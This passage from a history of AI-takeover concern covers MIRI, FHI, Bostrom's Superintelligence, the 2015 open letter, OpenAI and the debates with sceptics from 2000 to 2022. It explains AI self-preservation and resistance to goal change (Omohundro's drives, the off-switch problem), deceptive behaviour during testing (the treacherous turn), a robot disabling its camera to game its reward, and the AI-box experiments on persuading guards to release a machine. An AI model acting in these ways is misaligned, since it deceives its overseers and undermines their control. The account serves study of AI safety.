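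Joy's trouble with the remedies is probably the better explanation. Relinquishment gave supporters very little to do about robots in 2000, when nobody was close to building one that would need banning. The Foresight Institute was already drafting guidelines for nanotechnology, so much of the discussion moved to nanotechnology. Heron reported in *Bill Joy in NYT* that Joy later suggested making companies insure risky research against catastrophe and letting guilds of scientists restrict dangerous knowledge. Both ideas suited biology better than AI, and he didn't set up a body to promote either.

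Joy also disliked policy work. He told the Computer History Museum that policy was "something I'm not very good at and is also depressing", and that he had chosen to work on solutions, above all to climate change. He became a partner in a venture-capital firm, which in 2006 raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation. In an interview that June, *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), he talked at length about flu and terrorism and didn't mention intelligent machines. He was confident that computer chips would become another hundred times more powerful, and hoped that cheap computers would be "a great force for peace".

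## The first organisations devoted to the risk, 2000 to 2013

A few months after Bill Joy's article appeared, Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the first lasting organisation in the field, on 27 July 2000. They had discussed the idea in May at a Foresight Institute gathering, and had hardly any audience when they started. Yudkowsky, who was 20 and had no university education, became the institute's full-time researcher.

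The institute's original aim was to build a superintelligence. In an announcement the following April, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that it planned to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself. The institute was trying to bring about the intelligence explosion that Good had described. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it began developing a programming language for the project in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

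The founders did think about safety. They told the tax authorities that their purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But Yudkowsky only came to believe between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and he later called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

The institute changed more slowly than he did, and Burden and colleagues say it is unclear when it stopped trying to bring about advanced AI. In 2008 it was still helping to pay for OpenCog, a project to build general AI led by Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research until 2010. That year the institute added improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology to its official purpose. Building a smarter-than-human machine gradually became a last resort, but even the 2013 version of the purpose ends with doing so "as necessary".

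### Donors and accounts

The institute survived its first years because it cost very little. In May 2004 the Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004) asked major donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and the first of them pledged $2,000. Adjusted for inflation, the whole appeal was for less than the £4,000 Donald Michie had requested for his study group in 1973. Yudkowsky was also willing to make this his only work, unlike Michie's colleagues, who had other work and lost interest.

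Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, gave the institute its first large sums. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched $100,000 of other people's donations. In *SIAI* (2011), an outsider deciding whether to donate examined the institute's tax filings and found that most of the donations in 2007 came from Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The outsider had expected many small gifts and worried about the reliance on a few rich people, but decided to donate anyway.

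Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, joined them in the winter of 2010 to 2011, when he and Edwin Evans matched donations up to $125,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists totals of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 from Tallinn. Tallinn's total includes matching funds and runs to 2026, so it doesn't show how much he gave in the early years.

The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* give yearly figures from 2010.

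| Year | Revenue | Donations | Spending | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $644,669 | $201,200 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $955,744 | $320,630 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 | $428,321 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 | $301,389 |

In 2010 the institute paid salaries only to its officers, though it may also have paid contractors. A theft could easily damage an organisation this small. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, uncovered the theft of $118,803, nearly a fifth of what the institute spent in 2010. The institute made her chief compliance officer that December.

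### Summits and a forum

The institute found it harder to recruit people than to raise money. In 2003 Yudkowsky wrote that it needed "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. He instead wrote a long series of essays, almost daily at times, on Overcoming Bias, a blog Robin Hanson had started in November 2006. In February 2009 he used the essays to start LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking where AI was one of many subjects.

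The institute soon called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". Yudkowsky also began publishing a Harry Potter novel online in 2010, and several of the institute's larger donors first discovered the institute through it. None of this depended on newspapers, which helps explain how the institute could grow while the press paid little attention to machine takeover.

The institute founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for a wider public, with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, and held the first one at Stanford in May 2006. Admission was free until 2008, and by 2010 the Summit was making a surplus. Many people knew the word "singularity" from Kurzweil's optimistic book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted the singularity for 2045. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* describes the whole field in these years as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to improve human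 beings through technology, so the institute drew its audience largely from people who looked forward to superintelligence, despite its own worries about it.

### Oxford and Cambridge

Nick Bostrom came from the same circles as Yudkowsky but had a doctorate in philosophy. In 2005 he became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which studied existential risk and other large questions about humanity's future. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008 with a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky. In 2011 the institute surveyed participants at its own conference about when human-level AI would arrive, one of the few such surveys that AI Impacts lists from the period.

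In March 2012, the Singularity Institute's director counted these as the only two major research institutes in the world that concentrated on existential risk. Later that year, Tallinn founded a third, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. The centre covered extinction-level dangers from any technology, so Rees could join while keeping his low opinion of Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts.

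Tallinn was already matching gifts to the Singularity Institute in December 2010, and he has named the institute as a key source of his views. Fortune (2020) instead traces his concern to his early investment in the AI company DeepMind, which is doubtful because DeepMind started only in 2010. Fortune also lists him as a prominent donor to the Oxford institute.

### Friendly AI, drives and paperclips

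Wiener advised people to make sure that the purpose they give a machine is the one they want. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) treats this as a design problem. As Burden and colleagues describe the design, the machine's main goal is to become friendlier, meaning more beneficial to humanity. It treats its current idea of friendliness as provisional and updates it from experience. Such a machine would have a reason to accept correction, because that would help it reach its goal.

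Somebody still has to decide what counts as beneficial. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The machine would act only where people's improved wishes agreed. Under this proposal, the father in "The Monkey's Paw" would get what he would have asked for had he known that the £200 would be compensation for his son's death. Yudkowsky didn't settle how much agreement was enough, and he meant the proposal as a design philosophy, not a blueprint. Much of Wiener's problem also remains, since a mistake in the instructions for working out people's improved wishes could be as disastrous as a badly worded wish.

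Others hoped to keep the machine confined. Vinge had argued that it would persuade people to release it, and Yudkowsky tested this by playing the machine himself, with volunteers as guards. In three trials, two in 2002 and one in 2005, every guard released him. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody can tell what persuaded the guards, and three volunteers are a tiny sample. But the results are a reason not to be confident that a guard would refuse.

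Wiener had left open why a machine would have any wishes of its own. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro addressed that question in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", which starts with a machine that pursues some goal, no matter which. The machine can't achieve its goal if someone destroys it, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has a reason to acquire resources and improve itself, because both would help with almost any goal. And it has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would then no longer work towards the old one.

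These drives are examples of the "subsidiary intentions" that Arthur Samuel had allowed for in 1960. Nobody writes "stay switched on" into the program, and the machine needs no will in Samuel's sense. Omohundro's machines would resist people without resenting them. The older picture of a resentful machine was still common, and in 2004 the legal scholar Richard Posner worried about machines that would refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species".

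Omohundro's argument holds only if the machine knows that people can switch it off, can do something about it, and gains enough by resisting to justify the effort. A chess program meets none of these conditions. He also assumed that the machine chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal. Burden and colleagues point out that humans often don't behave like this, so an intelligent machine might not either.

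Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he published under that name in 2012, holds that a machine of any intelligence could have any goal. It answered the common objection that a truly intelligent machine would realise that a harmful goal was foolish. By intelligence Bostrom meant roughly skill at "prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning", and on that definition the thesis is hard to deny. Some philosophers think that real intelligence includes seeing which goals are worth having, but a machine would need only the kind of skill Bostrom meant to take control of human affairs. A more important limit is that the thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to give their machines.

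Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, is a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it could make more by turning the whole Earth, people included, into a paperclip factory. It also works out that people would try to stop it, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it stops them first.

Asking for only a million paperclips might not help. The machine could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it would have a reason to keep recounting, and to build more and more equipment to do so. Telling it to stop once it was 99% sure might work for paperclips, but people want machines to do things much harder to specify, such as curing cancer without experimenting on patients against their will.

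All this assumes a machine so powerful that people can't stop it. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this assumption on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving machine to become vastly more capable very quickly, while Hanson expected gradual progress. Hanson also saw conflict between people and machines as an example of the ordinary conflict between generations when things change quickly. If he was right, people would probably see weaker machines misbehave first and could learn from it.

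### The AI profession's own inquiry

Few AI researchers took part in these discussions. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of respondents to an informal poll thought it would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. But Kurzweil's popularity was making some researchers uneasy. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

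AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 members, including the chairs. They included Margaret Boden, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, and Sebastian Thrun, who worked on self-driving cars. None came from the Singularity Institute or the Oxford institute. Nineteen members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, in California, where biologists had agreed on safeguards for genetic engineering in 1975.

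Horvitz and Selman (2009) played down the parallel with the biologists' meeting in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had met during a moratorium on experiments that were advancing fast, while AI researchers openly called their field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". One of the panel's three groups considered loss of control. The others dealt with shorter-term problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and with legal and ethical questions.

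The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". But it saw value in research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", partly to find out how likely one was. If that likelihood still needed research, it was premature to reassure the public.

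Its members didn't all agree, either. David McAllester, who chaired one of the groups, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that computers would definitely outthink humans eventually, perhaps within a couple of decades. He expected an "AI chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improved itself. In *The Singularity*, Fortnow (2009) disagreed because he believed people think in ways computers never can.

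Panel members presented the findings on 15 July at IJCAI (2009), a leading AI conference. Eleven days later the *New York Times* ran the story on its front page. The headline, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), suggested nearly the opposite of what the panel had concluded, but the article reported that the researchers "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligences and were more concerned about lost jobs, criminals and robots that kill. Horvitz told the newspaper that "technologists are replacing religion" and, like Rees, compared their ideas to the Rapture. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said the meeting had made him want to speak out more, particularly about the collection of personal data.

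The newspaper expected a full report that year, but none seems to have appeared. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced a long-running Stanford study of AI's effects back to the panel. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. He wrote that many researchers had changed their minds five years later, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear.

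### Critics and a new name

The Singularity Institute's management and publication record were both open to criticism. It had no strategic plan or donor database until Luke Muehlhauser introduced them. He had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was running the institute by November. In March 2012 he reported that it had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011. He offered this as evidence of improvement, but it also confirmed how little the institute had published before.

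One explanation was that the institute had kept some technical work private to avoid speeding up the development of AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Outsiders couldn't read this work, so donors had to take the explanation on trust. It also fits badly with the institute's support for OpenCog, whose purpose was to build general AI.

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, looked closely at the institute. In February 2011 the institute's staff told him about a plan to convene experts on subjects unrelated to AI, such as diet and nutrition. In May 2012 he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell didn't plan to recommend the institute. He also doubted that a powerful AI had to pursue goals, since people might build it as a tool that only gives advice, like a map program. This was a serious objection to Omohundro's argument, though Vinge had already warned that a much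 cleverer adviser might manipulate the people it advised.

Some recognition came from within the field of AI. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky.

Muehlhauser responded to the complaints about research by doing more of it. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he wrote "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" and counted more than 30 research papers to date. That month the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a private teaching organisation, and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. A separate Center for Applied Rationality took over the institute's training in clear thinking.

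The institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 30 January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). Burden and colleagues give the year as 2012, presumably because the institute agreed to the change that December. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute's new website reflected a shift from "movement-building" to technical research (MIRI, *Welcome to Intelligence.org*, 2013).

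Without the Summit, the institute's spending fell by almost half in 2013, and it ended the year with net assets of $1.78 million. It held five workshops that year on logic, probability and reflection (how a system can reason about itself). This work was closer to academic mathematics than to the AI research of the time, where the most striking progress since 2012 had come from neural networks.

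## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the 2015 open letter, 2014 to 2022

In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, who studied vision and learning at MIT, said that describing the content of an image was among the hardest things a machine could attempt. He expected it to take at least twenty more years. A month later Google announced a neural network that wrote captions for photographs, such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) reports that Poggio dismissed the captions as automatic associations. But Stuart Russell told the magazine that nearly everyone he spoke to in the field was seeing progress they hadn't expected.

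Like an expert system of the 1980s, each new network did one job, but the same general method worked for vision, speech and translation. Tom Mitchell, who had been at the 2009 Asilomar meeting, no longer felt there were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew.

### From Barrat's book to Musk's warnings

Public attention grew over about a year and a half. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out on 1 October 2013 and got a modest but respectful reception. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that existing AI had no tendency to preserve itself or gather resources, though he thought Barrat was right to ask whether that would last. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind and set up an AI ethics board. That spring the physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area to reduce existential risks.

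On 1 May the physicist Stephen Hawking published an article in the *Independent* with Russell, Tegmark and a fourth scientist. University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) reprints some of it. The four wrote that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity to people who hear from a superior alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades and reply, "OK, call us when you get here." The comparison presupposes that something superior is on its way, which most AI researchers of the time would have disputed.

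Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in Britain in July 2014. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter in August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That month the book ranked seventeenth on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books. In October Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulation. Shanks (2015) quotes these remarks in *Perils of Artificial Intelligence*.

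Hawking told the BBC on 2 December that advanced AI could end the human race. The film *Ex Machina* came out two weeks later. In it, a robot manipulates a man into releasing her, much as Yudkowsky had persuaded his volunteers. Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence. In February Sam Altman, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Timelines.

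Hardly any of these famous people did AI research. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) complained that the media focused relentlessly on Musk, Hawking and Gates. She was a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had Musk and Hawking on its advisory board, so the institute had contributed to that focus.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom had planned a book on existential risks of every kind, but the chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into a separate file. *Superintelligence*, the book that resulted, opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to protect them. They look for an egg first and put off working out how to tame an owl.

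Bostrom didn't argue that such machines were close. The median answer in his own poll of researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, and he thought the respondents should have allowed more for later dates. His argument starts with what might happen afterwards. He treated the speed at which a system's intelligence improves as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

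Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. At first people supply the effort. After a "crossover" point the system does most of the work on itself, so the effort grows with its intelligence. If the difficulty stays the same, growth becomes exponential. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out, and intelligence increases by only a fixed amount each year. Good had left out this question of shrinking returns, and Bostrom's framing at least makes it easy to see what an explosion would require.

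If the leading project is a year ahead of its rivals and the jump to superintelligence takes a month, it will finish the jump before any rival begins its own. Bostrom called the result a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one project could get its way across the whole world. If the jump takes decades, several projects will probably be at similar stages and can hold one another back.

A system with that advantage would do whatever its goal required, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and Omohundro's drives gave reasons to expect trouble from most goals. Bostrom therefore spent much of the book on ways to control such a system, and found that the obvious ones fail. A machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips", in an example from his colleague Stuart Armstrong. A machine that only answers questions might still act in the world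 to find the answers.

Bostrom described a weakness of testing that he called the treacherous turn. A machine that understands its situation has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and to stop behaving well once it is strong. Its good record would then be no evidence of its goals. Joshua Lederberg had wanted experience to validate programs that nobody understood, but experience with such a machine would mislead people.

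Many of these ideas were already in circulation. Miles Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, noted that earlier work had mostly consisted of conference papers, edited collections and journalism. He judged Bostrom's version clearer, more rigorous and more complete than any of it, and thought it refuted the "null hypothesis" that people could go on ignoring the subject. He was less impressed by the chapters on policy, which urge AI projects to collaborate but don't explain how to get competing companies to do so. Bostrom was also an Oxford professor published by a university press, so academics could cite him more comfortably than an online forum or Harry Potter fan fiction.

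Brundage collected several objections to the fast jump. Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is only a name for many separate mental skills, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no single project could pull far ahead of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster, which weakens the case for a crossover. Yoshua Bengio, a neural-network pioneer in Montreal, suspected that growing complexity might put up a "wall" that limits any mind. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people and aren't superintelligent. (That shows only that size isn't sufficient.)

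The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepted that nobody yet knew how to solve the control problem, but in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) he argued against delaying AI for that reason. He thought people could reasonably start a project with an unsolved problem if they had good grounds to expect a solution. Bostrom worried that solving the control problem might take longer than building a superintelligence. He conceded in *Superintelligence* that many of the book's points were "probably wrong", and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

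### A letter that sceptics could sign

In January 2015, at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, Tegmark brought together leading AI researchers and people from MIRI and Bostrom's institute, who had been absent from the 2009 panel. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee made up mostly of insiders, including Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman and the three founders of DeepMind. The organisers invited no reporters and asked participants not to repeat what others had said.

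The programme began with law and economics. The session on the intelligence explosion was on the second evening, with Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk as speakers and Vinge and Yudkowsky on the panel. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that people were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom spoke.

The open letter followed on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signers that day, and the total later passed 11,000. The text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention superintelligence, extinction or takeover. It calls the possible benefits huge and recommends research on "avoiding potential pitfalls". Its central demand, which few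 engineers would dispute, is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

The takeover question was in a longer document that accompanied the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) began *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* with jobs, the law on self-driving cars, privacy and reliable software. They illustrated bad goals with a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to collect as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. They then turned to machines that surpass people at most intellectual tasks, and compared research on making them safe to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely.

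For this comparison, Russell and colleagues wanted researchers to accept only a "non-negligible" probability that someone would build such machines in the foreseeable future, not that the machines would take over. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and thought the fears were overblown, could therefore both sign. For the same reason, the signatures are poor evidence of how many researchers feared a takeover. Selman said that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us".

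Journalists mostly missed the letter's restraint. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists thirteen outlets that covered the letter. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), on the technology site CNET, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". The BBC reported in its headline that experts had pledged to "rein in AI research", which the letter doesn't propose. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Popular Science accused such journalists of lying and described the institute as in no particular hurry about superintelligence. The magazine soon had to add an update, because Musk had just promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial and had talked about a disaster from which civilisation might not recover.

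### Where Musk's money went

Musk gave the money to the Future of Life Institute to distribute as grants. Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July 2015 the institute named 37 winners to share about $7 million over up to three years. The total was roughly ten times what MIRI had spent in 2013. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a new AI policy centre led by Bostrom and run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million because it was impressed by the selection.

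The funded projects covered as wide a range of topics as the letter. Russell's group at Berkeley studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, and MIRI worked on keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Heather Roff studied human control of autonomous weapons. Only some of this work concerned takeover, but the grants made it normal for researchers to apply for funding to study the subject. Joy had reached as large an audience in 2000 but had not offered research funding.

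### OpenAI and a research programme

On 11 December 2015 Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Its purpose was to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without needing to make money. Altman had warned about the same technology ten months earlier. Ilya Sutskever, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the letter, left Google to direct OpenAI's research.

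OpenAI's reasoning resembles that of the Singularity Institute in 2000. If someone is going to build a dangerous machine anyway, it may be better for careful people to build it first. Unlike the institute, OpenAI had the money to try, and it gave DeepMind a well-funded rival. Bostrom had wanted projects to cooperate because a race would tempt each to cut corners on safety.

Safety research meanwhile acquired problems that an ordinary machine-learning student could work on. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper barely discusses superintelligence, and most of its examples involve a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or switch off its own camera if its reward depends on seeing no mess. The camera example is a version of Wiener's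 problem of the badly chosen purpose, in a form that researchers could test on a computer. The paper also covers how a robot could explore without doing damage, how it would cope with surroundings unlike those it trained in, and how people could supervise it when they had time to check only a little of its work.

That August, Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.6 million over two years. Holden Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012, was by then running Open Philanthropy and had made AI risk one of its priorities.

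One of the centre's early results dealt with the off switch. Burden and colleagues explain that Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues had shown why the problem is awkward for a machine with a fixed goal. If the machine scores being switched off too low, it will resist. If it scores being switched off too high, it will provoke people into doing so. If it scores being switched off and staying on equally, it has a reason to take big gambles and have itself shut down whenever they go badly.

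Russell's group proposed a machine that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose it is considering an action with a 60% chance of gaining the owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the owner 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. If the machine instead announces its plan and leaves its off switch alone, the owner will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 6. The machine therefore prefers to keep the switch. This answers Omohundro's argument that a machine would resist being switched off, but it depends on the owner judging well, and the benefit disappears once the machine is certain that it knows what the owner wants.

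### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal of concerns about machine takeover. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng worried about employment instead. A year later Ng told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that talk of evil AI was helping to "whitewash" the loss of jobs. He saw no clear path to sentient machines and thought they might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

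Sentience is irrelevant, since a paperclip machine could be dangerous without feelings. The Mars comparison is a better argument because it is about timing, and people do waste effort on problems that later generations can solve more easily. But it fails if nobody can tell how much time there is. The two cases also differ because companies were spending billions of dollars on making machines more intelligent, while nobody was spending that much to fill Mars with people.

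On the day Ng spoke, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in the first of five games in Seoul. It won the match 4–1. Less than two years earlier, Bostrom had written that programs might need about a decade to beat the world champion. The match had an enormous audience, particularly in East Asia, but the public mostly heard about it as a story about a game.

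AlphaGo sharpened the debate among people who already took takeover risk seriously. In October 2017 DeepMind described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules alone. After three days of practice, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple method could produce sudden gains. Hanson replied that he had never denied that a program could improve quickly at a single narrow task like Go.

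### Etzioni's survey and the reply

The best-known attempt to count the sceptics also began in March 2016. Etzioni had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ask 193 of its fellows when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
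| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted one of Bostrom's main supporters as evidence against him. They said the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, and that ignoring a danger because it is more than 25 years away would mean ignoring climate change.

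They are right that the survey measured only timing. Their own figure comes from Bostrom's poll of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Over half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 answered, and a bad outcome could be mass unemployment.

Dafoe and Russell also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One example of an expert being badly wrong about a breakthrough doesn't establish how often this happens, and AI's own history has more examples of the opposite mistake, predicting breakthroughs too early, as Simon and Good did. Dafoe and Russell described the danger in terms close to Wiener's, as the use of "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified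 its objectives". They wrote that Wiener had stated the problem in 1960 and that it was still unsolved.

Etzioni welcomed what he saw as agreement that the press had misrepresented Bostrom, and apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Etzioni had co-written a paper in 1994 arguing that society would reject autonomous software without "some credible means of making them safe", and he told Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement was about time scale. He added that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years, a claim that has not held up well.

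The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called people who raised such concerns Luddites. Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites* that managing the effects of powerful technology was "common sense".

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar. Participants adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. Most are about research culture, privacy, fairness and who shares in the benefits. The last five are about the long term and go well beyond the 2015 letter. One would subject systems that improve themselves to "strict safety and control measures." The last is that superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals and all of humanity, which is nearly word for word a principle from Bostrom's book.

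Leading researchers had endorsed a principle about superintelligence at the same place where, eight years earlier, a panel had wanted to reassure the public. Endorsing it was easy because the principles could not be enforced and nobody expected to need the one on superintelligence soon. Another principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but it includes no guidance for a company whose rivals won't cooperate.

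In July 2017 Musk told American state governors that AI was an "existential threat". A week later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible". Their quarrel made headlines around the world, but neither man made an argument that hadn't already been made in 2014.

### The lull of 2018 to 2022

In 2015, Khatchadourian asked Bostrom about researchers' growing interest in privacy, jobs and weapons. Bostrom said, "My fear is that it would swallow up the concerns for the longer term."

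Public debate focused largely on more immediate harms than machine takeover, ones that had identifiable victims and that legislators could act on at once. In February 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs that guessed people's sex from photographs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A month later newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used the personal data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. Andrew Yang ran for the American presidency in 2020 on the threat of automation to jobs.

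The evidence that attention to takeover fell is indirect, because nobody counted articles about it during these years. The *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of AI and risk rose most steeply after 2022. There were few later events like those that had made news in 2014 and 2015. At the end of 2018 MIRI, which had once used summits to reach the public, decided to keep its research private by default.

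Safety research expanded inside the laboratories. DeepMind's safety researchers built small grid puzzles to test programs for unsafe behaviour, such as disabling their own off switch. Existing programs did poorly, which the researchers called unsurprising because nobody had designed the programs for such tests. In 2017 the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing down what a backflip was. A person compared about 900 pairs of short clips, picking the better one each time, and the program learned a goal from those choices. This method partly gets around Wiener's problem, because people can often recognise what they want when they can't specify it, but it also rewards a machine for whatever looks good to the person watching.

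Researchers also criticised Bostrom's argument during the quiet years. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that a technology usually arrives after slightly worse versions of itself, so a sudden jump was unlikely. Ben Garfinkel of Oxford questioned the claim that most goals lead to trouble. He observed that most possible aeroplane designs have an open window somewhere, yet engineers don't build those. Burden and colleagues conclude that the case for danger survives in a weaker form, since people could also lose control gradually to many systems that each pursue a slightly wrong target. Michie's group had feared something similar for cities in 1972.

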